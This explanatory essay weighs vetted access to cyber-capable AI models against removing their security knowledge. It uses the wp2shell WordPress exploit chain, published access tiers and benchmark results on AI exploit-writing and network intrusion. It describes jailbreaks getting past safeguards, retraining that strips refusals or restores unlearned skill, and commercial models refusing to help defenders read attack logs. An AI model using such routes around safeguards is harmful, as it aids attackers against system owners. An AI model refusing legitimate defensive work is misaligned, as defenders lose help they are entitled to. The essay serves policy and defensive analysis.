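# Verified access to cyber-capable AI models, compared with removing their security knowledge

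## The security knowledge that defenders and attackers share

Large language models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. Both the people who defend computer systems and those who break into them want that skill. Developers can limit misuse in two broad ways. Under capability removal, a developer changes the training so that the model either never acquires the skill or loses it later. Under verified access, the developer keeps the skill in the model but gives access only to people and institutions whose identity and purpose it has checked. Removal takes the skill from defenders along with everyone else, while verified access keeps it for some defenders but requires somebody to run checks that other people will try to evade. The question is which policy leaves defenders better placed against attackers, and for which kinds of model.

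The difficulty is that security knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protection and harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes defensive and offensive work as often resting on "the same underlying knowledge and techniques". Even for a single bug, the overlap varies a good deal from one step of the work to the next.

### One bug, from discovery to detection

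A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in its setup, that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weak procedures and controls. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to take control of a system or damage it.

In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, found a way to take over websites that run WordPress, the software behind roughly a third of the web. The attack, which soon became known as wp2shell, needed no password and no mistake by the site's owner.

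Kues used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on WordPress's public source code. According to Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours*, the team adapted a prompt that OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem. The prompt asked for a way to run commands on the server without logging in, with up to four agents (instances of the model working on the task) and at least six hours of effort. The model first found an SQL injection flaw, which lets text from a visitor enter the instructions that the site sends to its database. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) acknowledges that criminal groups and state-linked hackers can run the same workflow, which cost about $25 in computing. Others were also examining that part of the code, and WordPress's release note credits a separate team of three with reporting an injection flaw.

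A suspected flaw may turn out to be harmless in practice, so researchers build a *proof of concept*, an exploit that demonstrates the problem. Kues confirmed the injection on a test site by extracting the administrator's email address, then asked the model whether it could turn the flaw into full control. According to Cyber Security News, the model returned a working chain of steps about four hours later, and Kues needed longer than that to understand and document it. Defenders' and attackers' knowledge overlaps most at this step, because code that proves the flaw to a maintainer on a test site will also work against a stranger's site.

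Maintainers have more reported flaws than they have time to fix, so they prioritize them partly by a standard severity score from 0 to 10. Wordfence's *PSA* (2026), an alert from a company that sells a firewall for WordPress sites, lists the injection at 7.5, or "high". A second flaw, in the way WordPress handles bundled requests, scores 9.8, or "critical", because an attacker can combine it with the injection to run code on the server. Someone who didn't see how the two could be combined would have given them lower priority. Attackers also rank flaws, by how much money they can bring in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* notes that exploit brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for a flaw of this kind.

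Defenders' and attackers' work starts to differ at patching, since an attacker has no interest in repairing the code. Kues reported the chain privately. *Important Security Update* (2026), a blog post by WordPress's co-founder Matt Mullenweg, credits this with giving hosting companies and networks time to block the attack before the fix went out. WordPress released the fix on 17 July and forced it onto sites where it could.

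A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. WordPress's release note listed the three files it had changed, and anyone could compare the old versions with the new, a technique called patch-diffing. ELLIO, a firm that tracks attack traffic, thinks the speed of the attacks suggests that attackers did this. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) puts the first probing at 23:29 UTC on the day of the release. Searchlight Cyber held back its technical account over the weekend to give site owners time to update. Its *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) reports that two other research teams, Calif and Hacktron, rebuilt the full attack chain without that account in those two or three days. Exploit code from other sources was already circulating, and mass exploitation began less than two days after the patch. So even the most plainly defensive step gave attackers knowledge, and both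 sides read the patch closely enough to rebuild the attack that weekend.

**Writing a detection rule.** A detection rule makes monitoring software raise an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. *wp2shell hits WordPress* describes how engineers at Elastic, which sells such software, ran a public exploit from start to finish in a laboratory and recorded which rules fired. They needed the attackers' own tool to do this. A rule tied to the tool's folder names would be fragile, because an attacker can rename a folder in seconds. A web server that suddenly starts a command shell is much harder to disguise, so they built the lasting rules on that behaviour. Defenders also write such rules using *malware analysis*, which means taking a malicious program apart to learn what it does. An attacker with a copy of the monitoring software could run the same experiment to learn what sets off no alarm.

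The outcome was better than the timeline suggests. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports more than 11 million blocked attempts, but the company's response team had not seen the rise in compromised sites that usually follows a flaw of this size. Wordfence credits the forced updates, the shared firewall rules and the flaw's discovery only two major releases after it entered the code. This is one vendor's account of its own cases, and plenty of software cannot force updates on its users. Paying customers also got help earlier. Searchlight Cyber warned its customers two days before the patch, and Wordfence gave paying customers a firewall rule on 17 July that users of its free firewall were not due to receive until 16 August.

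### Where the two kinds of work part

Defenders and attackers need the same knowledge to find, prove and rank a flaw. Kues then reported the flaw, while the attackers whose traffic Wordfence recorded went on to create administrator accounts on other people's sites. Such accounts let an intruder upload a back door and then clear the traces.

Some defenders also attack systems, with permission. A *penetration test* is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses, and a *red team* is the group that carries it out. Under one definition in NIST's *penetration testing*, testers use "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers" and look mostly for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw. wp2shell was a combination of this kind.

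Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a sorting of security tasks that makes the boundary more exact. It has four categories:

- *Benign* work includes fixing known flaws, managing patches, reading logs and taking malware apart.
- *Low-risk dual use* includes finding vulnerabilities that other available models or tools can already find.
- *High-risk dual use* includes writing exploits, penetration testing, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.
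- *Prohibited* uses include ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data and evading security software.

A defender's week of work on wp2shell falls into three of the four categories on this list, with the exploit itself in the high-risk one. Anthropic says that whether work in that category is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation. The text of a request for an exploit cannot prove that the target's owner has agreed to the test. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading security software, but it bans them because the potential harm is so high.

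### Three levers

If a request does not reveal its purpose, a developer can make the model less capable, make it refuse, or find out who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies support, covers all three in its survey of practice, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

*Capability removal* changes the model itself. A developer can filter security material out of the training data, leave security tasks out of later training, or try *unlearning*, which means training a finished model further to erase particular knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filtering out all dual-use content would make the model much less useful for legitimate science, medicine and security. It also warns that a model may develop a dangerous skill by combining harmless material, and that a user can supply the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation.

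*Safeguards* block the use of a model's skill without removing it. They include refusals, which the developer trains into the model, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) says that safeguards "leave the underlying capability intact", whereas data filtering keeps the material out of the model's training. The paper places unlearning closer to safeguards than its name suggests, because a little retraining can restore the knowledge.

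*Access tiers* are levels of permitted use, each with its own checks, safeguards and duties. A person who passes the checks may use the model for tasks it refuses to do for the public.

Verified access and knowledge removal differ most when a model's weights leave its developer's control. Weights are the numbers inside a model that are set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Thieves sometimes steal the weights, but often the developer publishes them on purpose. The model then has *open weights*, which means anyone can download, run and retrain it.

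| Lever | What the model still knows | Who can use the skill | If the weights leak or the developer publishes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability removal | Less about security, though it may infer some of what is missing | Nobody at full strength, defenders included | The gap stays in the file. A new owner has to teach the skill back, which takes little effort after unlearning and more after thorough filtering |
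| Safeguards for everyone | All that it learned | Nobody, for the tasks they block, except people who get past them | Classifiers stay behind on the developer's servers. A short retraining can strip out the refusals |
| Access tiers | All that it learned | People and institutions that pass the checks, within the limits of their tier | The checks no longer apply, and anyone with the file can work towards the freest version |

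Access tiers are hardly an option for a model with open weights, because the developer can't control who uses it after release. Removing security knowledge is the one safeguard that stays with the weights when they are copied, though imperfectly. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can use either approach.

### Why a tier depends on safeguards

Access tiers depend on safeguards rather than replacing them, because a tier relaxes safeguards for some users. If a model answered every security question from every user, nobody would bother to apply for approval. Approval would also be useless if filtering had already removed the model's security skills, since the model couldn't help approved users either.

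OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same request vary with the user's level of access. A user asks for a working proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers a version scanner or detection rules instead. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live target, GPT-5.5 refuses even the verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group under stronger checks, carries out the test. OpenAI says it did not intend the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and that the training mainly made it more permissive. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes similar tiers, which adjust the safeguards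 on shared models. However, a tier can add some skill as well as loosen restrictions, since OpenAI described the earlier GPT-5.4-Cyber both as lowering "the refusal boundary" and as fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities.

This design has two weaknesses. Someone who finds a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards, can use the blocked skill without verifying their identity. Approved accounts can also be misused, either by their owners or by someone who steals a password. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests pairing tiers with strong identity checks, security duties for approved users, and monitoring for unusual patterns of use. It adds that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate for people who handle classified material, so some of the most sensitive work could be monitored less closely.

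Developers can combine restricted knowledge with vetted access. One could serve a filtered model to the public and a complete one to vetted users. Roland and colleagues consider this arrangement ideal, but too expensive when each model has to be trained separately. OpenAI says that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting access is enough alone. In practice, developers often have to decide how much to rely on each.

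### The evidence that bears on the choice

Reasoning about incentives and substitutes can identify what either policy's success depends on, such as whether an attacker turned away by one developer can use another model, but not how large the effects are. Controlled tests can partly measure those effects. Some measure *uplift*, which is how much better people perform a task with a model than with the tools they had before, and others measure how much skill a model retains after an attempt to remove it. However, a test on a practice network leaves out much of what makes a real organisation hard to attack or defend.

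The access programmes publish rules on who may apply and what approval permits, but these are weak evidence of how staff apply them. Results from defenders with early access are more relevant because they concern flaws in real software. However, most of these results come from the companies that sell the models or from their partners, and there is no matching group of defenders without access. People whom the programmes refused or delayed describe problems that success stories leave out, but those who complain are not a random sample.

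Older verification schemes, such as banks' "know your customer" rules, offer a longer record. For decades, banks have had to establish who a customer is before serving them. How well that experience applies to AI models depends on whether a model's skill is as easy to track as money. Reports of people evading identity checks show which methods work against which controls, but they are little help in estimating how often evasion succeeds, because the most successful cases go unreported.

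## The argument for vetting users instead of removing knowledge

A developer can't tell from an exploit what it will be used for, so it has to consider who is asking or refuse everyone. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes a general version of this argument for AI. One of its examples is a developer that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who wants to use the model for diagnosis.

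The reasoning depends on a difference between facts and instructions. A country can reveal how many warheads it has and keep other facts secret. Instructions are harder to share selectively, because the knowledge a user needs to use a technology at all is enough to use it for anything. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online could use the full model, while the rest couldn't produce any text.

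That example concerns missing code rather than missing training data, and a model trained on filtered data can still be partly capable. The argument therefore applies to capability removal only where defenders and attackers need the same knowledge. Writing an exploit takes the same knowledge for either purpose, but installing patches requires much less of what an attacker needs to know.

Shevlane's alternative, *structured access*, lets people use a model on the developer's servers without giving them the model file. The developer decides who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from copying or retraining it. The developer can also monitor use, change the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Nobody can recall a model file once it is published, and anyone who has it can pass it on.

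### Differential access

Shevlane was mostly concerned with preventing harm. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a framework for cybersecurity that gives equal weight to helping defenders. It calls the strategy *differential access*, which means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. The institute's complaint was that developers often judge a capability by its worst uses without asking which defenders could safely adopt it. The framework has three approaches:

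- Under *Promote Access*, the developer spreads the capability widely, for instance by publishing the weights or subsidising security start-ups. This suits low-risk skills, and skills that freely available models already have.
- Under *Manage Access*, the developer checks identities and opens particular skills to particular groups. This suits medium and higher risks, but it takes staff and new technical controls, and it can slow down legitimate defenders.
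- Under *Deny by Default*, only a few defenders get the capability, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. The framework reserves this for systems that could, for example, give a small criminal group the abilities of a state.

Even Deny by Default is meant to help some defenders. The institute expects an "offensive overhang" without that help, in which defenders have no experience with the tools that a hostile state may have built or stolen.

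To choose an approach, the developer rates the model's security skills on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state, and a model's overall rating is its highest score in any area. The scale uses skill as a proxy for risk because the institute considers risk too hard to assess directly for now. The institute leaves developers to decide at which rating one approach should give way to the next.

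The developer then ranks defenders by *maturity* and *criticality*. Maturity is how well an organisation secures itself and how readily it can adopt new tools, and criticality is how much everyone else depends on it. Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services score high on both and are called "Keystone Defenders". Many operators of power and water systems are "Low-Maturity Critical Actors". They often run decades-old control equipment and employ few people who know AI, so the developer suggests reaching them through the security vendors that already serve them. "Force Multipliers", such as independent researchers and universities, are skilled but less critical. They have lower priority than the other two groups, and would probably be among the first to lose access if the risk rose sharply, because they are numerous and hard to oversee. Kues, who found wp2shell, would probably belong in this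 group, so cutting it off could mean losing discoveries like that one.

The framework's sample tiers follow from this ranking. Keystone Defenders get the full model with minimal safeguards and could use it to automate plainly malicious operations. Smaller vendors, start-ups and researchers can get a proof-of-concept exploit, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. The model blocks dual-use security requests from everyone else.

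Four schemes show how a developer might apply all this:

- An accelerator for the energy sector (Promote Access) gives many vendors and start-ups early access and higher usage limits, so that they can build tools for operators who couldn't build their own.
- Dual-use authorisation (Manage Access) blocks exploit requests by default and lets verified researchers through, with extra logging and stronger login checks.
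- A rapid response force (Manage Access) brings together a few Keystone Defenders to find and fix flaws in their own software before they release it.
- Adversarial testing as a service (Deny by Default) keeps the model with its operator, who attacks clients' systems at their request and reports the weaknesses. Clients never touch the model, but they may have to open sensitive systems to the operator.

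Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, resembles the rapid response force. It gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, Anthropic's most cyber-capable model at the time. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in *Beyond Glasswing* that the framework, which they helped to write, had suggested Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation a year earlier, and that all three became partners. They compare managed access to a quarantine. AI now finds flaws faster than people can test and install patches, and a head start gives software makers time to catch up. But managed access also divides defenders into those who have it and those who don't, and makes a developer's claims about its model hard for outsiders to check.

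OpenAI argues against restricting cyber-capable models to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects central decisions about "who gets to defend themselves" and favours objective criteria such as identity verification. But a company that writes the criteria is still deciding who gets access, and an identity check doesn't show what somebody intends. OpenAI's action plan also bases its tiers on "mission need" and "defensive impact", which somebody has to judge.

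### A screening example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people and organisations apply to use a model on its developer's servers, and that 1% of them are malicious. Vetting stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of the defenders. As a result, 8,910 defenders and 10 attackers get access. Vetting refuses 990 defenders and 90 attackers, so 92% of the applicants it refuses are honest.

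Let *v* be the average value of serving one defender, and *h* the average harm that an admitted attacker does with the model. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker had an equally good substitute, in which case admission made no difference. An admitted attacker's net harm is then h(1 − q). If removal works perfectly, nobody gains and nobody does harm, so vetting beats removal when

8,910v > 10h(1 − q)

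In other words, removal wins only if an attacker's net harm is more than 891 times the value of serving a defender.

With the same numbers, a developer that admitted everyone would serve 990 more defenders and 90 more attackers than one that vetted users. The developer should therefore admit everyone if the net harm per attacker is below 11v, vet users if it is between 11v and 891v, and remove the skill if it is above 891v. Both thresholds depend on the assumptions.

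| Assumption changed | Defenders served | Attackers admitted | Removal wins if net harm per attacker exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,910 | 10 | 891v |
| 10% of applicants are malicious | 8,100 | 100 | 81v |
| Vetting stops only half of the attackers | 8,910 | 50 | 178v |
| Vetting wrongly refuses half of the defenders | 4,950 | 10 | 495v |
| Vetting wrongly refuses nobody | 9,900 | 10 | 990v |
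| There is also a 5% chance that the weights leak to 1,000 attackers who never applied | 8,910 | 60 on average | 149v |

When the alternative is removal, missed attackers matter far more than refused defenders. Eliminating wrongful refusals would raise the limit only from 891v to 990v. Refusals matter much more when the alternative is admitting everyone. If vetting wrongly refused half of the defenders, it would be worth doing only above 55v instead of 11v. The share of malicious applicants also has a large effect, and it may rise above 1% because a programme known for supplying exploits will attract people who want them.

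If half of the attackers have an equal substitute, *h* has to exceed 1,782v for removal to be better than vetting. If 90% do, it has to exceed 8,910v, and if all of them do, removal achieves nothing. This supports OpenAI's position, because its *trusted access for cyber* predicts that many cyber-capable models, some with open weights, will soon be widely available. But the argument also applies to vetting, a step OpenAI doesn't take. As *q* approaches 1, the net harm falls below 11v, and vetting is no longer worth the 990 refusals.

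Defenders can find substitutes too. If half of each group has one, the benefit and the harm both halve, and *h* again only has to exceed 891v. So substitutes strengthen the case for vetting over removal only if attackers find them more easily than defenders do. That seems plausible, since a hospital may have to follow rules about which software it can run, while criminals can ignore such rules. The effect of substitutes also changes over time. A new model has few at first, but open-weight models catch up after about eight months, according to Ee and Kraprayoon's reading of past trends.

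**Extreme cases.** Both *v* and *h* are averages, and a single extreme attacker or defender can dominate them. Suppose nine of the ten admitted attackers each do 10v of net harm and the tenth does 20,000v. The total is 20,090v, more than twice what the defenders gain, so removing the knowledge is better. Even an unlikely disaster can have this effect, because a 1% chance of 1,000,000v of harm counts as 10,000v. An intelligence service could do that much damage, but it may well have its own tools, so the more worrying applicant is a small group that has the motive and lacks only the skill.

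Suppose one defender maintains an operating system that millions of people use, and that serving it is worth 50,000v. If the developer admits it, the total benefit rises to about 58,900v, and removal is better only if the harm per attacker exceeds roughly 5,890v. But the developer could instead invite only that defender. The remaining defenders add about 8,900v and bring ten attackers with them, so the closed programme beats the wide one once the harm per attacker exceeds about 891v, the point at which removal seemed to win. The closed programme also beats removal by 50,000v, provided that nobody steals the defender's account. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, removal is therefore the best policy only if the developer can't find even one important defender it trusts, or can't keep the weights safe. This is a strong argument for Deny by Default over removal, though the closed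 programme doesn't help the thousands of other defenders.

The real values have to be estimated from evidence. A developer knows how many applicants it refuses, and appeals can reveal some wrongful refusals, but it can't count the attackers it failed to detect. Estimating h(1 − q) requires uplift tests and records of real attacks, and estimating *v* requires comparing similar defenders with and without access.

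The value will also vary between defenders. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Kraprayoon says that a powerful model alone won't make a hospital with a tight budget and a small security team more secure. Somebody also has to build tools that fit the hospital's work and help staff install them. A programme could therefore approve thousands of such organisations yet add very little to the left side of the inequality.

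### What removal has in its favour

If a model's security knowledge is removed, nobody has to vet its users. Users don't have to submit documents or accept monitoring, there are no approved accounts to steal, and no sales team has a reason to approve a doubtful customer. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that developers design their access programmes without a full view of the threats, and that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved in them.

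Governments know more about the threats, but involving them creates a different problem, because they may influence who gets access. Rosen and O'Brien describe a US executive order that sets up a voluntary arrangement for the most capable models. The government can use such a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. A defender in another country might reasonably prefer a rule that applies to everyone.

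Access programmes tend to favour organisations that already have resources. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which considers structured access for academic researchers, leaves open how to keep such programmes from entrenching existing inequalities. Removing knowledge treats everyone alike, but it can also have unequal effects. A well-funded attacker who can't use one model will find or train another, while a school with a single IT administrator probably won't.

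The best argument for removal is that vetting stops working once the weights are public. A developer that plans to publish them must choose between a complete model and a weakened one. With the invented numbers, a complete model would reach 9,900 defenders and 100 attackers, so perfect removal would be better if the net harm per attacker exceeded 99v. If the developer could vet users instead, that harm would have to exceed 891v for removal to be better.

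Moonshot, a Chinese company, faced this choice in October 2026 and reduced the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It removed security-related data from the model's training before the planned release of the weights, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026). The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber capability. This is an argument about *q*, because publishing the weakened model gives attackers little that is new if other models can already do whatever it can.

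All these figures assume that removal works perfectly, which favors removal. Suppose the 100 attackers keep a tenth of their ability to do harm, whether because they retrain the model, as Shevlane warns, or because the filtering was incomplete. Together they do as much harm as ten fully equipped attackers, the number that vetting lets through. Where vetting is possible, it is then the better choice however large *h* is, unless the weakened model still gives defenders 90% of the original value. Harm may not shrink in proportion to skill, since a model that can complete only half of an attack might be harmless. Still, removal has to be very thorough to compete with fairly good vetting.

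### The case for open release

Vetting and removal both let the developer decide who gets cyber capabilities, and some defenders object to that more than to either policy. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that open models give defenders the same kind of capability that attackers can get, and that a few well-resourced organisations would otherwise control it. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But defenders who rely on a model hosted by its developer can lose access through a policy change or a mistaken refusal.

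An open model also lets an organisation keep sensitive material on its own machines and inspect how its tools work. After an intrusion at Hugging Face, staff used an open model to read the attack logs because commercial models had refused, according to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*.

In the screening example, if a private copy is worth 1.5 times as much to each defender as vetted access to a hosted model, open release is better than vetting up to a net harm of 66v per attacker, instead of 11v. But a developer can't withdraw a published model, so *h* has to include whatever people do with it for years afterwards.

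Hugging Face also argues that Mythos's results come from a whole system, including computing power and software built for the task, and that others could build comparable systems around smaller models. If so, substitutes will be common and restricting any one model will matter less. But many small defenders lack the computing power and expertise, so publishing the weights wouldn't give them the whole system.

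Shevlane responds to the worry about concentrated power by suggesting that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so the developer would not have to decide alone. Shevlane also doubts that wide distribution makes power more equal. Widely available handcuffs, for example, mostly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. The comparison works well for surveillance tools but less well for tools that find software flaws, because an independent researcher can accomplish a lot with a good one.

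BloodHound, a free tool that maps the chains of permissions an intruder could follow through an organisation's network, supports the case for openness. SpecterOps (2026), the security firm that maintains it, says the tool let defenders see the same paths that attackers used and decide where to block them. The firm wants more defenders to have access to advanced AI as well, but calls for authorisation and safeguards for these models.

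## Tests of what AI models add to attack and to defence

The screening example used invented values for the harm an attacker could do with a model and the chance that the attacker has an equally good substitute. Controlled tests can help replace both with evidence. Researchers give several models the same target, tools and budget, so that differences in the results come mostly from the models. Finding a flaw, exploiting it and patching it are separate skills, and a model that is good at one can be poor at another. A developer can therefore learn little about whom a model would help from a single score for "cyber ability".

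### Finding, exploiting and patching the same software

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, BountyBench, that tests agents on 40 flaws in web applications, all from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Detecting, exploiting and patching are separate tasks, each scored pass or fail. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's Codex coding agent with the model o3 passed 90% of the patching tasks, 47.5% of the exploiting tasks and 12.5% of the detection tasks.

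The tasks behind those numbers weren't equally hard, so the results may be less favourable to defenders than they look. In the exploit and patch tasks, the agent received a description of the flaw, but in the detection task it had to find one by itself. A patch passed if it stopped the known attack and left the software working, so it may not have fixed the underlying mistake.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, focused on finding and patching software flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that searched widely used open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and they also found 18 real ones. To prove a find, a system had to supply an input that triggered the flaw, which is much less than an attacker needs. The results therefore show that automated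 systems could find and repair flaws in 2025, but not how well they could have exploited them.

Models have improved a lot since then, though perhaps not evenly. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models in June 2026. They put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. Its gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Project Glasswing's partners had reported more flaws but had also spent much more looking for them.

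### How far a model gets with a known flaw

ExploitBench measures only exploitation. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs websites send to it. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw, the patch that fixed it and the usual debugging tools, but no example of an attack. Attackers are in much the same position after a patch comes out, and so were the teams that rebuilt wp2shell over a weekend.

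Earlier benchmarks often counted a crash as a successful exploit. Lee and Brumley instead divide exploitation into 16 capabilities in five levels of increasing control. The main barrier is V8's sandbox, which confines the memory that web programs use, so a bug there doesn't expose the rest of the process's memory.

| Level | What the exploit has to do | Capabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
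|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | Run the function and the lines that the patch changed | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger it | Make the vulnerable version fail where the fixed one doesn't | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Gain control inside the sandbox | Locate or forge V8's objects, or read and write its confined memory | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Get outside the sandbox | Locate, read or write memory elsewhere in the process | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
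| Take over | Redirect the program, then run code of the attacker's choice | 2 | 18 | 1 (redirected only) | 0 | 0 |

The model columns show the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each level in at least one of three attempts. An attempt could last up to 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use.

A program does the grading, so a model can't pass with a false claim of success. To check whether an exploit can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, the grader places a random number there, and the exploit must return it. The grader uses a new number in each of three rounds and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds in all of them. For the highest capability, the exploit must give the browser engine's main thread a random new name, which an ordinary web program can't do.

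All nine models could read a patch and reach the faulty code. Four rarely got beyond triggering the flaw, and four more usually got no further than the sandbox. The ninth, Mythos Preview, which was not open to the public, exploited 18 flaws to run its own code. The eight public models were tested through their ordinary interfaces, so safeguards may explain some of the difference between their results and Mythos Preview's.

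These results bear on Hugging Face's argument that Mythos succeeds because of a whole system, which others could build around smaller models. The surrounding software does matter. When GPT-5.5 ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool, it achieved a full exploit on one flaw for $17.80. Prompts that coached the model during an attempt raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but halved Gemini's number from 16 to 8. Even with this help, no public model came close to the 18 full exploits that Mythos Preview achieved with the same plain software as the other models. So in May 2026, at least for V8, most of the advantage came from the model, and restricting the model could keep that advantage from people who had the software.

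Defenders and attackers need different levels of this ladder. A crash is often enough to convince a maintainer that a flaw is real, and GPT-5.5 reached that level on 27 flaws. The later levels help a defender judge how severe a flaw is, but an attacker needs them. A developer could therefore let the public use a model to trigger flaws and require verification for the later levels. Someone would still have to decide where one level ends, because a crash is also the first step of an attack.

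### Attacks on whole networks

An intruder has to do more than write one exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out longer attacks by using *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to explore it, break into web applications, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. It then has to figure out how an unfamiliar program works, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and copy out data. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half of the work.

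Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, and the best of them did so in six or seven attempts out of ten.

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the same range and ExploitBench. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

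| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited fully, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without achieving a single full exploit, because the score includes partial progress. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, a small sample that is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

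Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, but the evaluators had to switch off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The table therefore compares US models as a developer could offer them to its most trusted users with a model that anyone can now download. An attacker who can neither pass the checks nor get around the safeguards may find Kimi K3 more useful than a better US model that refuses to help.

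#### Zero Energy

"The Last Ones" contains a path that its designers planted, so a model can do well by recognising familiar weaknesses. For a harder test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that it simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The corporate, management and research systems have separate accounts, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and protective software runs on the machines. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any account, and has to recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password for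 the research systems.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although a version of it had found wp2shell, a serious flaw in published source code, that summer. A model can therefore find such a flaw and still be unable to break into a well-run network. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

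The successful models experimented on the protected services, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. The advance is also a problem for capability removal, because a model that can work out a new attack from general knowledge of protocols and operating systems depends less on having read about old attacks.

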